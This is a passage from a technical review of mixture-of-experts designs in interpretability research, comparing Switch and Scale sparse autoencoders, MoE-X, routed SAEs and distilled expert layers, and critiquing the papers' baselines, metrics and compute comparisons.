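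The SAEs in this ablation may not have used equal compute. In a related analysis, the paper fixes the total at 64 experts and varies the number of active ones from 1 to 16, so the SAE with 16 active experts scores sixteen times as many entries as the SAE with one. If the ablation used the same layout, going from one active expert to two also doubled the compute. That probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, though, because a further eightfold increase brought little or no gain.

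### Whether the experts specialise

Xu and colleagues call an entry redundant if its cosine similarity with some other entry is above 0.9. At an L0 of 16, feature scaling cut the share of redundant entries by more than half, on top of the drop from running a second expert. If the similarity is between encoder rows, some of the reduction from scaling follows from its formula, which makes an expert's rows less similar.

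They then recorded which experts ran on 1,500 past-tense verbs. With several experts active at once, a small group handled most of the verbs, whereas the single-expert SAE spread them across many experts. They interpret this as a failure of the single-expert SAE to specialise, but its experts may specialise in something other than grammar. If the router can pick only one expert for "scored" and picks by subject matter, past-tense verbs will be spread across many experts. A router that can pick several can use one for the grammar and another for the sport. The test also needs a comparison with ordinary text, because an SAE that used the same few experts for everything would produce the same concentrated pattern. The load-balancing loss makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

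A third test is harder to interpret. It measures how many active entries two tokens share, averaged over pairs from a set of 13,500 verb tokens. With several experts, feature scaling lowered the overlap by about 6% on average, which Xu and colleagues count as greater diversity. With one expert, the overlap was already low, which they attribute to redundancy, since similar words can activate different copies of one feature. Feature scaling raised the overlap in that case, and they counted this as an improvement too. Both readings are plausible, but overlap can't be used to tell which design is better if a lower value is an improvement in one and a higher value in the other.

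In the paper's worked example, the router chose eight experts for "apples" in "I love apples but hate oranges completely". Expert 0 supplied entries for plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits, and expert 61 supplied one for words ending in "s". Expert 50 supplied two entries for Apple the company, and an entry in expert 53 had no single meaning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some entries are still polysemantic, that one expert has two entries for the same concept, and that expert 0 mixes grammar with botany. Running several experts together reduces duplication, but it doesn't make each expert specialize in a single topic.

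### Why the two papers disagree about the Switch SAE

Mudide and colleagues found that a Switch SAE beats a TopK SAE at equal compute. *Beyond Redundancy* also reports a comparison at equal compute, on the same layer of the same model, and there the Switch SAE fails to beat TopK. The dictionaries were of very different sizes:

| Comparison | SAE | Entries stored | Entries scored per token |
|---|---|---|---|
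| 2024, equal compute | TopK | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| | Switch, 8 experts | 196,608 | 24,576 |
| 2024, equal width | TopK | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| | Switch, 32 experts | 24,576 | 768 |
| 2025, equal compute | TopK | 768 | 768 |
| | Switch, 32 experts | 24,576 | 768 |
| | Scale, 64 to 256 experts | 24,576 | 768 |

The TopK SAE of 2025 has 768 entries for activations with 768 dimensions, so it has no room for the extra features that superposition would allow. It is a fair baseline for equal compute but very weak in absolute terms, and a Switch SAE with 32 times as many entries should beat it easily. In principle, the Switch SAE could at least come close to the TopK SAE's performance by storing the same 768 entries in all 32 experts.

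Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to redundancy. But for a Switch SAE of this size to hold only 768 distinct features, about 97% of its entries (31 of every 32) would have to be copies. Mudide and colleagues found 5% to 10%. They also found that a Switch SAE with 64 experts beat a ReLU SAE when both had 24,576 entries. It would therefore be surprising if a Switch SAE of the same total size, with only 32 experts, failed to beat a TopK dictionary of 768 entries.

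More likely, the Switch SAE in the 2025 comparison trained badly. The unstable training with one active expert also suggests this. The cause could be the weight on the load-balancing loss, the learning rate, or a router that never became confident, which would make the scaling of the reconstructions erratic. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only a rerun with shared code could confirm it.

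If it is right, the 37% to 43% reductions are weak evidence of how much a second expert adds to a well-trained Switch SAE. The next-best baseline was probably the 768-entry TopK SAE, and some of Scale SAE's advantage over it must come from having 32 times as many entries, which a Switch SAE also has.

The Scale and Switch SAEs are nearly matched in size and compute, since both store 24,576 entries and score 768 of them. The remaining difference in compute is the router, which has eight times as many weights with 256 experts as with 32. A better test would first tune the Switch SAE until it reproduced the 2024 results, and would include a Scale SAE without feature scaling. It would also need two TopK baselines, one with 768 entries to match the compute and one with 24,576 to match the width. The 2025 paper omits the wider baseline, so we can't tell how much of the loss relative to a TopK SAE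 of equal width the extra experts recover.

Two other papers show ways to design such a test. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) use separate controls to match the number of entries stored and the number scored per token, and every design selects the same number of entries. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a lower-compute encoder and a dense one on the same 250 million tokens at three dictionary sizes, then compared reconstruction quality with the amount of arithmetic each encoder needed.

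### Routing among layers

A router in an SAE can also choose which layer of the language model to use. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such an SAE, the RouteSAE, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. It has only one dictionary, a TopK SAE with 16,384 entries. The router adds up the residual-stream activations from the middle layers, picks one layer, and passes that layer's activation, multiplied by the router's probability, to the shared dictionary. The aim is to capture features that peak at different depths, such as word meanings in early layers and sentence patterns in later ones; the routing doesn't reduce the encoder's computation. At an L0 of 64, the RouteSAE yielded 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs and a 22.3% higher interpretability score, based on GPT-4o's ratings of 100 features per SAE. Shi and colleagues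 also tested a random router, which sometimes yielded more features than the learned one and scored above the single-layer TopK SAE but below the RouteSAE. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training on several layers, however the router chooses among them. Comparing reconstruction errors can't settle this, because the SAEs reconstruct activations from different layers.

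## MoE-X: an expert layer written as one wide sparse layer

Switch and Scale SAEs put small dictionaries where an expert layer has its experts. One can also read the same formula in reverse, treating the neurons inside the experts as dictionary entries that the model learned during its own training. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) start from this reading, then change the expert layer to make it more like a dictionary and call the result MoE-X.

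### The identity

Take an expert layer whose experts each have one hidden layer. Expert $i$ computes its neuron activations, $a_i = \sigma(U_i x)$, and multiplies them by an output matrix $V_i$, which has one column per neuron. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by the router, with $p_i = 0$ for every expert that doesn't run. Since $p_i$ is a single number, it can move past the matrix and multiply the activations instead:

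$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,V_i a_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,(p_i a_i) = \begin{bmatrix} V_1 & \cdots & V_N \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p_1 a_1 \\ \vdots \\ p_N a_N \end{bmatrix} = Vz$$

The wide matrix $V$ holds all the experts' output matrices side by side, and the long vector $z$ holds all their activations, each scaled by its expert's router weight. The product $Vz$ exactly equals the router-weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

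Suppose there are three experts with two neurons each, and the router gives them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The first expert's activations are (2, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). The third doesn't run. The code is then

$$z = (1.4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$$

and the output is 1.4 times the first column of $V$ plus 0.3 times the fourth. Each neuron acts as a dictionary entry, with a column of $V$ as its direction. It is active only if the router picks its expert and the neuron itself responds, which is also the rule in a Switch SAE. The formula is in fact the one for the Scale SAE without the TopK step.

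The four zeros in this code have two causes. The last two come from the router leaving out the third expert, and every expert layer produces whole blocks of zeros this way. The other two come from neurons that happened to be inactive inside experts that did run, and the standard design does nothing to ensure such zeros.

Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, had already derived the identity for a different purpose, to make language models more efficient. They describe a feed-forward layer as a memory with many cells, one per neuron, and an expert layer as a very wide memory cut into blocks. All the cells in a block share one router weight. They varied the block size and found that the model's predictions kept improving as the blocks got smaller, with little extra computation.

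Most current models use gated experts, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input. The identity still holds for them. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, write such an expert as a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes along a single column of the output matrix. But the product can be negative, so a gated neuron can push the output along its direction or against it, while an entry in a ReLU SAE can only push along its direction.

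### Three ways to match experts with entries

In the identity, a whole expert is a block of dictionary entries. *Mixture of Group Experts for Learning Invariant Representations* (Kang, Tian and co-authors, 2025) instead treats each expert as one entry. The expert's output $E_i(x)$ is a column of the dictionary, and the router weights are the sparse code. The Mixture of Wide Experts architecture of November 2026 treats single coordinates of the layer's output as entries.

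| What counts as an entry | Its direction | Its coefficient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole expert | The expert's output, which changes with the input | Router weight | Mixture of Group Experts |
| One neuron in a block | A fixed column of the output matrix | Router weight times activation | MoE-X |
| One output coordinate | A fixed axis | The output's value on that axis | Mixture of Wide Experts |

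The problem with the first match is that an expert's output can change direction. Suppose the two columns of an expert's output matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Activations of (2, 0) produce an output along the first axis, (0, 2) along the second, and (1, 1) along the diagonal between them. The router weight could be 0.7 in all three cases, so we could tell from the code that this expert ran, but not what it added to the residual stream.

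The weight doesn't even show how much the expert added, because a selected expert can still output a vector near zero (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*).

An expert with only one neuron doesn't have this problem. Its output is $\sigma(u \cdot x)\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors, so it always lies along $v$, as with a true dictionary entry. In this case the first two matches coincide. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) builds expert layers of this kind, called PEER.

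Kang, Tian and colleagues go beyond an analogy and interpret top-$k$ routing as solving a sparse representation problem, which means finding the few dictionary columns that best approximate a given vector $y$. But in an expert layer, $y$ is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, so the approximation is perfect by definition, even with a random router. Their formulation also requires more columns than dimensions, which their experiments don't have. For example, their test on small pictures of clothing uses 400 experts, each with 784 output numbers.

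The analogy did lead them to a useful training penalty. They arrange the router's probabilities in a grid and penalise scattered patterns of active positions, so that neighbouring experts come to handle similar inputs. With 32 experts, this raised accuracy on the image benchmark Tiny-ImageNet from 55.4% to 56.2%. The router's choices also changed less when the images were rotated or shifted. On a language benchmark, the penalty lowered perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better) from 84.8 to 82.1 for a small model, but only from 35.55 to 35.52 for a medium one. These benefits are modest, and they don't show that a whole expert behaves like one dictionary entry.

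### Where the match fails

Even at the level of neurons, an expert layer and an SAE have different training objectives. An SAE learns to reconstruct a fixed target, the activation vector, while an expert layer learns from the next-token loss and can settle on any code that later layers can use.

The LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction* proposes building a model out of SAE-like experts. A commenter warned that one unit active alone could mean "dog", another alone could mean "cat", and both together could mean "bird". Someone studying one unit at a time would never find the "bird" meaning. The commenter suggested training against a fixed target instead, such as the outputs of a larger model.

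The post's author replied with a plan to check whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies predict. That check would detect the bird, but it would also flag harmless pairs, such as units for plurals and for fruit, because some concepts occur together. One would still have to find out whether the pair means something that neither unit means alone.

Another difference is that an expert layer computes a new vector from its input instead of describing the input. An SAE entry detects a direction in a vector and writes it back into a copy of the same vector. A neuron in an expert reads the layer's input and writes to its output, so it can detect one thing and write another. For example, it might respond to the name of a city and write the direction for its country. In this respect an expert layer is closer to a transcoder. A full account of the neuron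 has to cover both what it responds to and what it writes, but detection scoring tests only when it responds.

The third difference is sparsity. SAE training limits how many entries are active, but ordinary expert training does not, and the experts' smooth activation functions almost never output exact zeros. An expert layer that runs 2 experts with 2,048 neurons each may therefore have about 4,000 active entries per token, compared with 20 to 200 in a typical SAE.

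But many of those activations are tiny. Cheng and colleagues removed the 60% of neurons with the weakest gate values from the active experts of several trained models, and performance hardly fell. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest share of neurons they could switch off while keeping 95% of a model's average benchmark score. That share was 26.5% for a model with one billion parameters and 89.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion.

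In the largest models, 2% of the neurons in the running experts were enough, as long as the shared expert, which runs on every token, stayed fully active. Qwen3.5-397B runs 10 routed experts with 1,024 neurons each, so 2% is about 205 neurons, close to the usual range for an SAE. The shared expert's neurons are in addition to these.

Routing probably doesn't cause this. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that activations inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B are about as sparse as those in the feed-forward layers of dense models.

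The small activations also matter more than these averages suggest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 90.6% with all its neurons and 76.0% with the weakest 60% switched off. Park and colleagues found that 5% of tokens accounted for 55% of the difference between the sparse and full models' predictions. After they trained a small network to set the threshold for each token and expert, the score rose to 89.8%, with 92.8% of neurons off on average. So the code inside ordinary experts is sparse on most tokens, but a few tokens need many more neurons.

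### How MoE-X makes the code sparser

MoE-X makes two changes to an ordinary expert layer. The first is to use ReLU inside the experts, which sets many activations to exactly zero. In a model with 8 experts of 2,048 neurons, of which 2 run at a time, the number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 out of 4,096 to a few hundred. Part of that drop occurs because GELU, the smooth function that ReLU replaced, gives many values that are close to zero but still count as active.

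The second change is to route each token to the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose of routing, so Yang and colleagues estimate the number from the weights. The input to neuron $m$ of an expert is $h_m = \sum_i w_{mi}\,x_i$. For each input coordinate $i$, they treat the weights of the expert's $D$ neurons as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. For a given $x$, every $h_m$ is then a sum of normal variables, and is itself normal with

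$$\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

A ReLU neuron is active when $h_m$ is positive. The probability of that is $\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expected number of active neurons is

$$\lVert a \rVert_0 \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

If the mean input is one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of the neurons should be active, or 325 out of 2,048. At two standard deviations below, the figure is 2.3%, or 47. The router prefers the second expert. It scores each one by

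$$s = -\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_h}\right) = 1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

then keeps the highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. (As printed, the paper's formulas for the implementation leave out a square root and divide by the variance, which could change the ranking of some experts.)

The estimate works well in practice, even though trained weights aren't random draws. Over 5,000 sentences, the scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the true number of active neurons. In a model with ReLU experts, this routing cut the number of active neurons per token from about 313 to 166. That is about 1% of the 16,384 entries in the full code, which is within the normal range for an SAE.

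This router has no weights of its own. It computes its scores from the experts' input weights, so when training raises an expert's score, it also changes those weights to make the expert sparser. The scores always lie between −1 and 1, which keeps the softmax outputs close together. For example, two experts with 4% and 8% of their neurons active get 0.52 and 0.48. The differences among the coefficients in MoE-X's code therefore come almost entirely from the neuron activations.

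The routing rule favors the experts that respond least, so an expert with no active neurons would get the best possible score and contribute nothing. The rule itself doesn't discourage this, but the prediction loss and a small load-balancing loss do.

Liu and colleagues tried nearly the opposite rule, choosing the experts whose neurons have the highest average input. This gave a perplexity of 14.80 on varied text, compared with 16.45 for an ordinary learned router and 15.75 for assigning each word to a fixed random expert. Since such different rules all produce working models, experts seem able to adapt to whatever inputs they receive. The case for sparse routing therefore has to rest on the interpretability measurements.

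The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups MoE-X with designs that enforce sparsity inside experts, and notes that these designs are still sensitive to uneven use of the experts.

### Width and sparsity in chess models

Yang and colleagues chose these changes after a pilot study on small language models trained on chess games written as lists of moves. Chess is useful here because results can be checked against the true state of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) had already used chess to design two measures for SAEs. Both start from 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

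Coverage measures how well single units match single properties. It is the average, over all properties, of the best F1 score any single unit achieves in detecting that property. The F1 score combines precision (how often the unit is right when it is active) and recall (how many of the true cases it catches). Board reconstruction measures how well the units predict the board together. Each unit with a precision of at least 95% for some property predicts that property whenever the unit is active, and the resulting board is scored against the real one.

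Karvonen and colleagues' best SAE on an 8-layer chess model scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. Linear probes trained on labelled boards scored 0.98 on both, so nearly all the information was present in the model's activations.

In the pilot study, Yang and colleagues trained similar models of different widths and measured the coverage of the neurons in layer 6. Coverage rose with width, and widening only the feed-forward layers raised it more than enlarging the whole model. Making the activations sparser, with ReLU or TopK, usually raised coverage too, especially in larger models, although the sparsest settings were not always the best.

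The widest model, with 8,192 neurons per layer, had a coverage of 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons per layer and an SAE of 4,096 entries scored 0.45. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that a wide enough model can be more interpretable than SAE features.

The comparison favours the wide model in several ways. Coverage scores each property by its best unit, so having twice as many candidates can only help. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 entries did better than those with 4,096.

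The units also come from different places. The neurons are inside a feed-forward layer, while the SAE reads the residual stream, which carries the output of all the earlier layers as well.

The paper describes the two systems as having a similar total number of parameters, but that is hard to reproduce. Without embeddings, the narrow model has about 25 million weights and its SAE adds about 4 million, while the wide model has about 75 million. Even with an SAE for every layer, the narrow model would total only about 59 million.

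The pilot is decent evidence that width helps, since width was the main difference between the models. It is much weaker evidence about SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues' score of 0.48 suggests that a better SAE would have closed some of the gap, though their score comes from a different model.

### The finished chess models

In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues compared models that use the same number of parameters per token. The dense models have 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The expert models have 8 experts of 2,048 neurons each and run 2 of them for each token, so they also compute 4,096 neurons per token but store 16,384. All of them predict chess moves about equally well, with a validation loss of 0.211 for MoE-X and 0.213 for the dense GELU model.

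| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, GELU, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary expert layer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Expert layer with sparse routing only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Expert layer with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| MoE-X trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |

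An ordinary expert layer, without either of MoE-X's changes, already gets nearly all of the gain in coverage. This supports reading an expert layer as a wide sparse layer, because the width and block sparsity are part of the ordinary architecture. It is also consistent with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in ordinary experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers.

The changes in MoE-X mainly improve reconstruction, and most of the improvement comes from ReLU. Sparse routing adds about 0.01 to each score with ReLU experts, but lowers coverage by 0.02 with GELU experts. The paper gives a single figure for each setting and no error bars, so differences of this size could be noise. In the dense model, ReLU lowered both scores, which doesn't fit the pilot's finding that sparsity usually helps.

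How training starts matters more than either change. MoE-X begins with experts copied from a trained dense model, a method called upcycling. Trained from scratch, it reached a reconstruction score of only 0.657, slightly below the dense model that had trained for longer. Yang and colleagues argue that an expert trained from scratch is at a disadvantage because it sees only a quarter of the tokens. They also found that coverage keeps rising with training even after the loss levels off. Their explanation is plausible, but the architecture alone doesn't produce the score of 0.840.

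Upcycling may also help by giving experts copies of the same neurons, which resembles the duplication in Switch SAEs. A neuron can respond only when its expert runs. Suppose a neuron detects a knight on f3 perfectly whenever its expert runs, and the router sends that expert a quarter of all positions, regardless of where the knight is. The neuron's precision is 1 but its recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 score of 0.40. If every expert starts with a copy of that neuron, coverage still depends only on the best copy, but reconstruction can use all the copies and detect the knight every time.

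This is a conjecture, but it fits the results. Upcycling raised reconstruction by 0.18 and coverage by only 0.03. The conjecture would also help explain why MoE-X, with 16,384 neurons, has lower coverage than the pilot's dense model with 8,192. If it is right, coverage understates how well the experts' neurons track the board, and some of MoE-X's high reconstruction score comes from storing the same detector several times.

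PEER and Monet, two architectures with far more and far smaller experts, scored below the dense GELU model on both measures, even though PEER's one-neuron experts are in form the closest match to dictionary entries. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the routing method both architectures use, which builds each expert's score from parts shared with other experts. But the limits on training and recall described above may also have lowered the scores, since each expert sees very few tokens. The result therefore doesn't rule out the one-neuron limit, but it does show that the form of a dictionary is not enough for a high score.

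### Language models

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text in two sizes, along with dense models built like GPT-2 and ordinary expert models, labelled Switch. The perplexities were as follows:

| Model | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 44.36 | 22.83 | 49.89 | 32.71 |
| GPT-2 small with an SAE | 49.16 | 31.60 | 55.33 | 38.21 |
| Switch small | 38.90 | 18.36 | 45.22 | 27.63 |
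| MoE-X small | 42.58 | 19.42 | 43.80 | 28.11 |
| GPT-2 medium | 35.70 | 17.19 | 37.87 | 24.31 |
| Switch medium | 34.71 | 15.43 | 35.41 | 20.82 |
| MoE-X medium | 35.16 | 14.78 | 35.01 | 21.34 |

MoE-X beats GPT-2 on every dataset, but it also uses more parameters per token (180 million against 124 million at the small size, and 555 million against 354 million at the medium size). Switch is a fairer comparison because its models have the same size and number of experts as MoE-X. The small MoE-X is worse than Switch on three of the four datasets, and the medium MoE-X is better on two and worse on two. A sparser code therefore seems to reduce prediction quality only slightly at this scale.

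To measure interpretability, the team ran detection scoring on 1,000 random neurons per model, with Llama 3.1 70B both writing the descriptions and testing them. The small MoE-X scored about as well as an SAE on GPT-2 small, and the medium one scored higher.

The paper lists 15 neurons from the small model with their descriptions. One responds to times of day, such as "evening" and "afternoon". Nearly all the others respond to the form of the text, such as hyphenated words, currency symbols, ellipses, hashtags and contractions. Neurons like these are easy to describe and test, and the list is too short to show how common more abstract neurons are.

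### What the comparison with sparse autoencoders holds fixed

The language comparison scores every system with the same procedure, which matters because detection scores depend so much on the procedure. For the small models, it also uses layer 8 in both. But the SAE again reads the residual stream, while MoE-X's neurons are inside the feed-forward layer, and the two belong to different language models, one of which predicts text better. The medium MoE-X differs further in size and depth, and there is no SAE on a medium model to compare it with. Its higher score could come from the larger model as much as from the architecture. The small-model comparison is the fairest, and its result is a tie.

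In chess, Yang and colleagues plot scores for models of several sizes and report that MoE-X beats an SAE with the same total number of parameters. The MoE-X model in the table above does not clearly beat an SAE. Its coverage of 0.428 is below the 0.45 that the SAE scored in Yang and colleagues' pilot, and its reconstruction score of 0.840 is about the same as the 0.85 of Karvonen and colleagues' best SAE.

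Yang and colleagues also argue that MoE-X is more faithful than the SAE. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised perplexity on OpenWebText from 22.83 to 31.60, whereas MoE-X loses nothing because the model computes with its neurons directly. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to explain everything the model does. But GPT-2's polysemantic neurons have the same advantage, so the case for MoE-X also needs evidence that people can understand its neurons.

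A closer comparison would fit a transcoder to the feed-forward layer of a dense model that matches MoE-X in prediction loss. With 16,384 entries and about 166 active per token, the transcoder would have the same width and sparsity as MoE-X's code and would describe the same kind of computation. The remaining difference would be that MoE-X learns its code as part of the model, while the transcoder is fitted afterwards.

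## Dense layers converted into experts after training

Most language models that interpretability researchers study have dense layers. Researchers can train an expert layer to imitate one of these layers, leaving the original model unchanged, instead of training a new model with experts. A transcoder also imitates a dense layer, but uses dictionary entries, so this method allows a direct comparison between experts and entries.

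The idea that dense layers behave somewhat like expert layers predates this work. *ReMem* (2025), a paper on vision transformers, reports that as few as 1% of the neurons in a ReLU layer may be active on a given input. This sparsity is greatest in the top layers of strong models. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2021 to convert dense models into expert models.

That evidence relies on neurons being switched off, but in models with smooth activation functions, a neuron's output is rarely exactly zero. Enric Boix-Adsera looked instead at the inputs to a layer.

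### Sparse inputs make single-neuron experts sufficient

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proposes that sparse expert layers can closely approximate the dense layers of trained transformers, with far fewer active weights. It first makes the assumption behind SAEs precise by defining a distribution of inputs as $(m,k)$-dictionary-sparse if there are $m$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ such that every input lies in the span of some $k$ of them. Real activations fit this only approximately, which adds an error term to what follows.

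The argument also needs the entries to be nearly perpendicular. Let $\hat v_i$ be $v_i$ scaled to length 1. For any set $S$ of $k$ entries and any $x$ in their span, there should be a small number $\gamma$ with

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} \hat v_i\,(\hat v_i \cdot x) - x \Big\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert x \rVert$$

In other words, measuring how far $x$ points along each entry, then adding up the entries scaled by those measurements, gives back nearly the same vector. For example, if two entries have length 1 and cosine similarity 0.1, and $x = 2\hat v_1 + \hat v_2$, the measurements are 2.1 and 1.2 instead of 2 and 1, because each one includes a small contribution from the other entry. The rebuilt vector differs from $x$ by 10% of the length of $x$.

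Under these two assumptions, sparse experts can reproduce any linear map $f(x) = Ax$. The proof gives each dictionary entry its own expert, with a single neuron:

$$E_i(x) = k\,A\hat v_i\,(\hat v_i \cdot x)$$

The neuron reads the input along $\hat v_i$ and writes along $A\hat v_i$. For each input, the router picks the $k$ experts whose entries span it and gives each a weight of $1/k$, which cancels the factor $k$. The layer's output is then $A$ applied to the reconstruction of $x$. The reconstruction is off by at most $\gamma\lVert x\rVert$, and $A$ can stretch this error by at most a factor of $\lVert A \rVert$, so for inputs of length 1 or less, the output is off by at most $\gamma\lVert A \rVert$.

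The proof assumes that the router finds the right entries. Boix-Adsera points out that the encoder of a TopK SAE already does this, and an ordinary router has the same form.

This expert layer is nearly identical to a transcoder. Each expert has a single neuron and therefore a fixed output direction. The only difference is that a router uses its own weights to select which experts run, much as in a Gated SAE.

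The guarantee gets weaker as more entries become active. Boix-Adsera expects $\gamma$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$, since that is the typical overlap between two random directions. But every active entry interferes with all the others, so with $k$ active entries in random directions, the typical error is nearer to $\sqrt{k/d}$. In Pythia-70M, a small language model with $d = 512$, the error would be about a quarter of the input's length with 32 active entries and about half with 128.

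### One active neuron against d

In the clearest case, every input is one of the $d$ standard basis vectors, all equally likely, and the layer only has to return its input. With $d = 4$, the input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ goes to the third expert, whose neuron reads the third coordinate and writes it back. Only that expert runs, and the output is exact. A dense layer needs at least $d$ neurons for this, because each neuron writes along a single direction and the outputs have to span all $d$ dimensions. Boix-Adsera therefore counts a $d$-fold reduction in active expert parameters.

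This count leaves out the router, which must score all $d$ experts to recognise the input. That takes $d^2$ multiplications, as many as the dense layer's first matrix, so in this example the experts save only work done after routing. Their code is also no sparser than the dense layer's. A dense ReLU layer with $d$ neurons would also have only one nonzero activation on each input, although it computes the other $d - 1$ neurons to get zero.

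Dense layers in language models are not linear. Boix-Adsera extends the theorem to polynomials of a fixed degree, provided that each dictionary entry's interactions with the rest of the input can be written as a sum of at most $r$ products. Experts with a number of neurons proportional to $r$ are then enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether the layers of a real language model meet this condition.

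### Why Gaussian inputs are different

For inputs without sparse structure, Boix-Adsera proves nearly the opposite. Suppose that the $d$ coordinates of $x$ are independent Gaussian draws with variance $1/d$, so that $x$ has an average squared length of 1. Let $m$ be the number of experts, $k$ the number that run on each input and $w$ the number of neurons in each. If the router gives its chosen experts equal weights, the error in reproducing the identity map satisfies

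$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(x) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{c}{d}\,\big(d - C\,k\log m - k w\big)$$

for some fixed positive constants $c$ and $C$. When $kw$ is below $d/2$ and $k\log m$ is a small enough fraction of $d$, the error therefore stays above a fixed amount, however well one trains the experts.

The proof divides the input space into regions, one for each set of experts that the router can select. Inside a region, the layer is a small network with $kw$ neurons, so its output depends on only $kw$ linear projections of $x$. If $kw$ is less than half of $d$, changing $x$ along more than half of its dimensions has no effect on the output within that region. The layer could still do well if inputs in the region barely varied along those dimensions. But a region that narrow contains very few Gaussian inputs, and a limited number of such regions can't cover the distribution.

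The term $k\log m$ reflects how much information the router's choice can carry about the input. With exponentially many experts, the layer could work as a lookup table in which each expert returns one memorised vector for a tiny region of the input space.

This bound may be uninformative at practical sizes. With 128 of 10,000 experts active, $k\log m$ is about 1,179, more than twice the width of Pythia-70M. The theorem explains why the shape of the input distribution should matter, but it doesn't predict how an expert layer of that size will behave.

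### The distillation tests

Boix-Adsera tested the hypothesis by distillation, which means training a new network (the student) to match the outputs of an existing one. The existing networks were the middle feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M. The student trained on about 4 million inputs to the layer, collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Another 200,000 inputs were held out for testing.

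The expert students had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, plus an always-active shared expert with as many neurons as there were active single-neuron experts. For comparison, dense students had the same number of active neurons and no others. Boix-Adsera also trained every kind of student on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real inputs.

On real inputs, expert students explained more of the variance in the layer's output than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In some cases for Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, an expert student matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. On Gaussian inputs, expert students had no significant advantage.

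For Pythia-70M, whose layer has 2,048 neurons, students with 256 active neurons left the following share of the variance unexplained:

| Shared neurons | Single-neuron experts active | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 2.97% |
| 64 | 192 | 2.50% |
| 128 | 128 | 2.28% |

All three results are better than we would expect from the theorem. With 128 random directions active, the proof's construction would miss roughly a quarter of the input's squared length. Either the directions in real activations interfere less than random ones, or training finds a better solution than the one in the proof.

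The Gaussian control is the best part of the experiment. An expert student stores far more weights than a dense student with the same number of active neurons, so one would expect it to do better for that reason alone. But the extra weights didn't help on the Gaussian data, so the expert student's advantage on real activations must depend on some property of those activations beyond their mean and covariance.

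The eightfold reduction is in active neurons, not computation. To save work, the students' routers first compress the input to 128 numbers (256 for Pythia-410M) and then score the experts. For Pythia-70M with 100,000 experts, routing still takes about 12.9 million multiplications per token, compared with 2.1 million for the entire original layer. The experts themselves contain 102 million weights, more than all of Pythia-70M. With 10,000 experts and 256 active neurons, the student needs about three quarters as many multiplications as the original layer.

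### What a good approximation leaves open

In theory, sparse inputs are sufficient for experts to approximate a dense layer well, and the experiments show that good approximations exist. Neither result implies that the trained experts correspond to the features an SAE would find.

One reason is that several dictionaries can fit the same inputs. Suppose each input lies either in the plane of the first two coordinates or in the plane of the next two, and the inputs are spread evenly over each plane. The four coordinate axes form a dictionary with two active entries per input. Rotating both axes of a plane by 45 degrees gives another dictionary that works just as well, and single-neuron experts built from either one reproduce the identity map perfectly. An SAE could therefore learn one dictionary and the experts the other.

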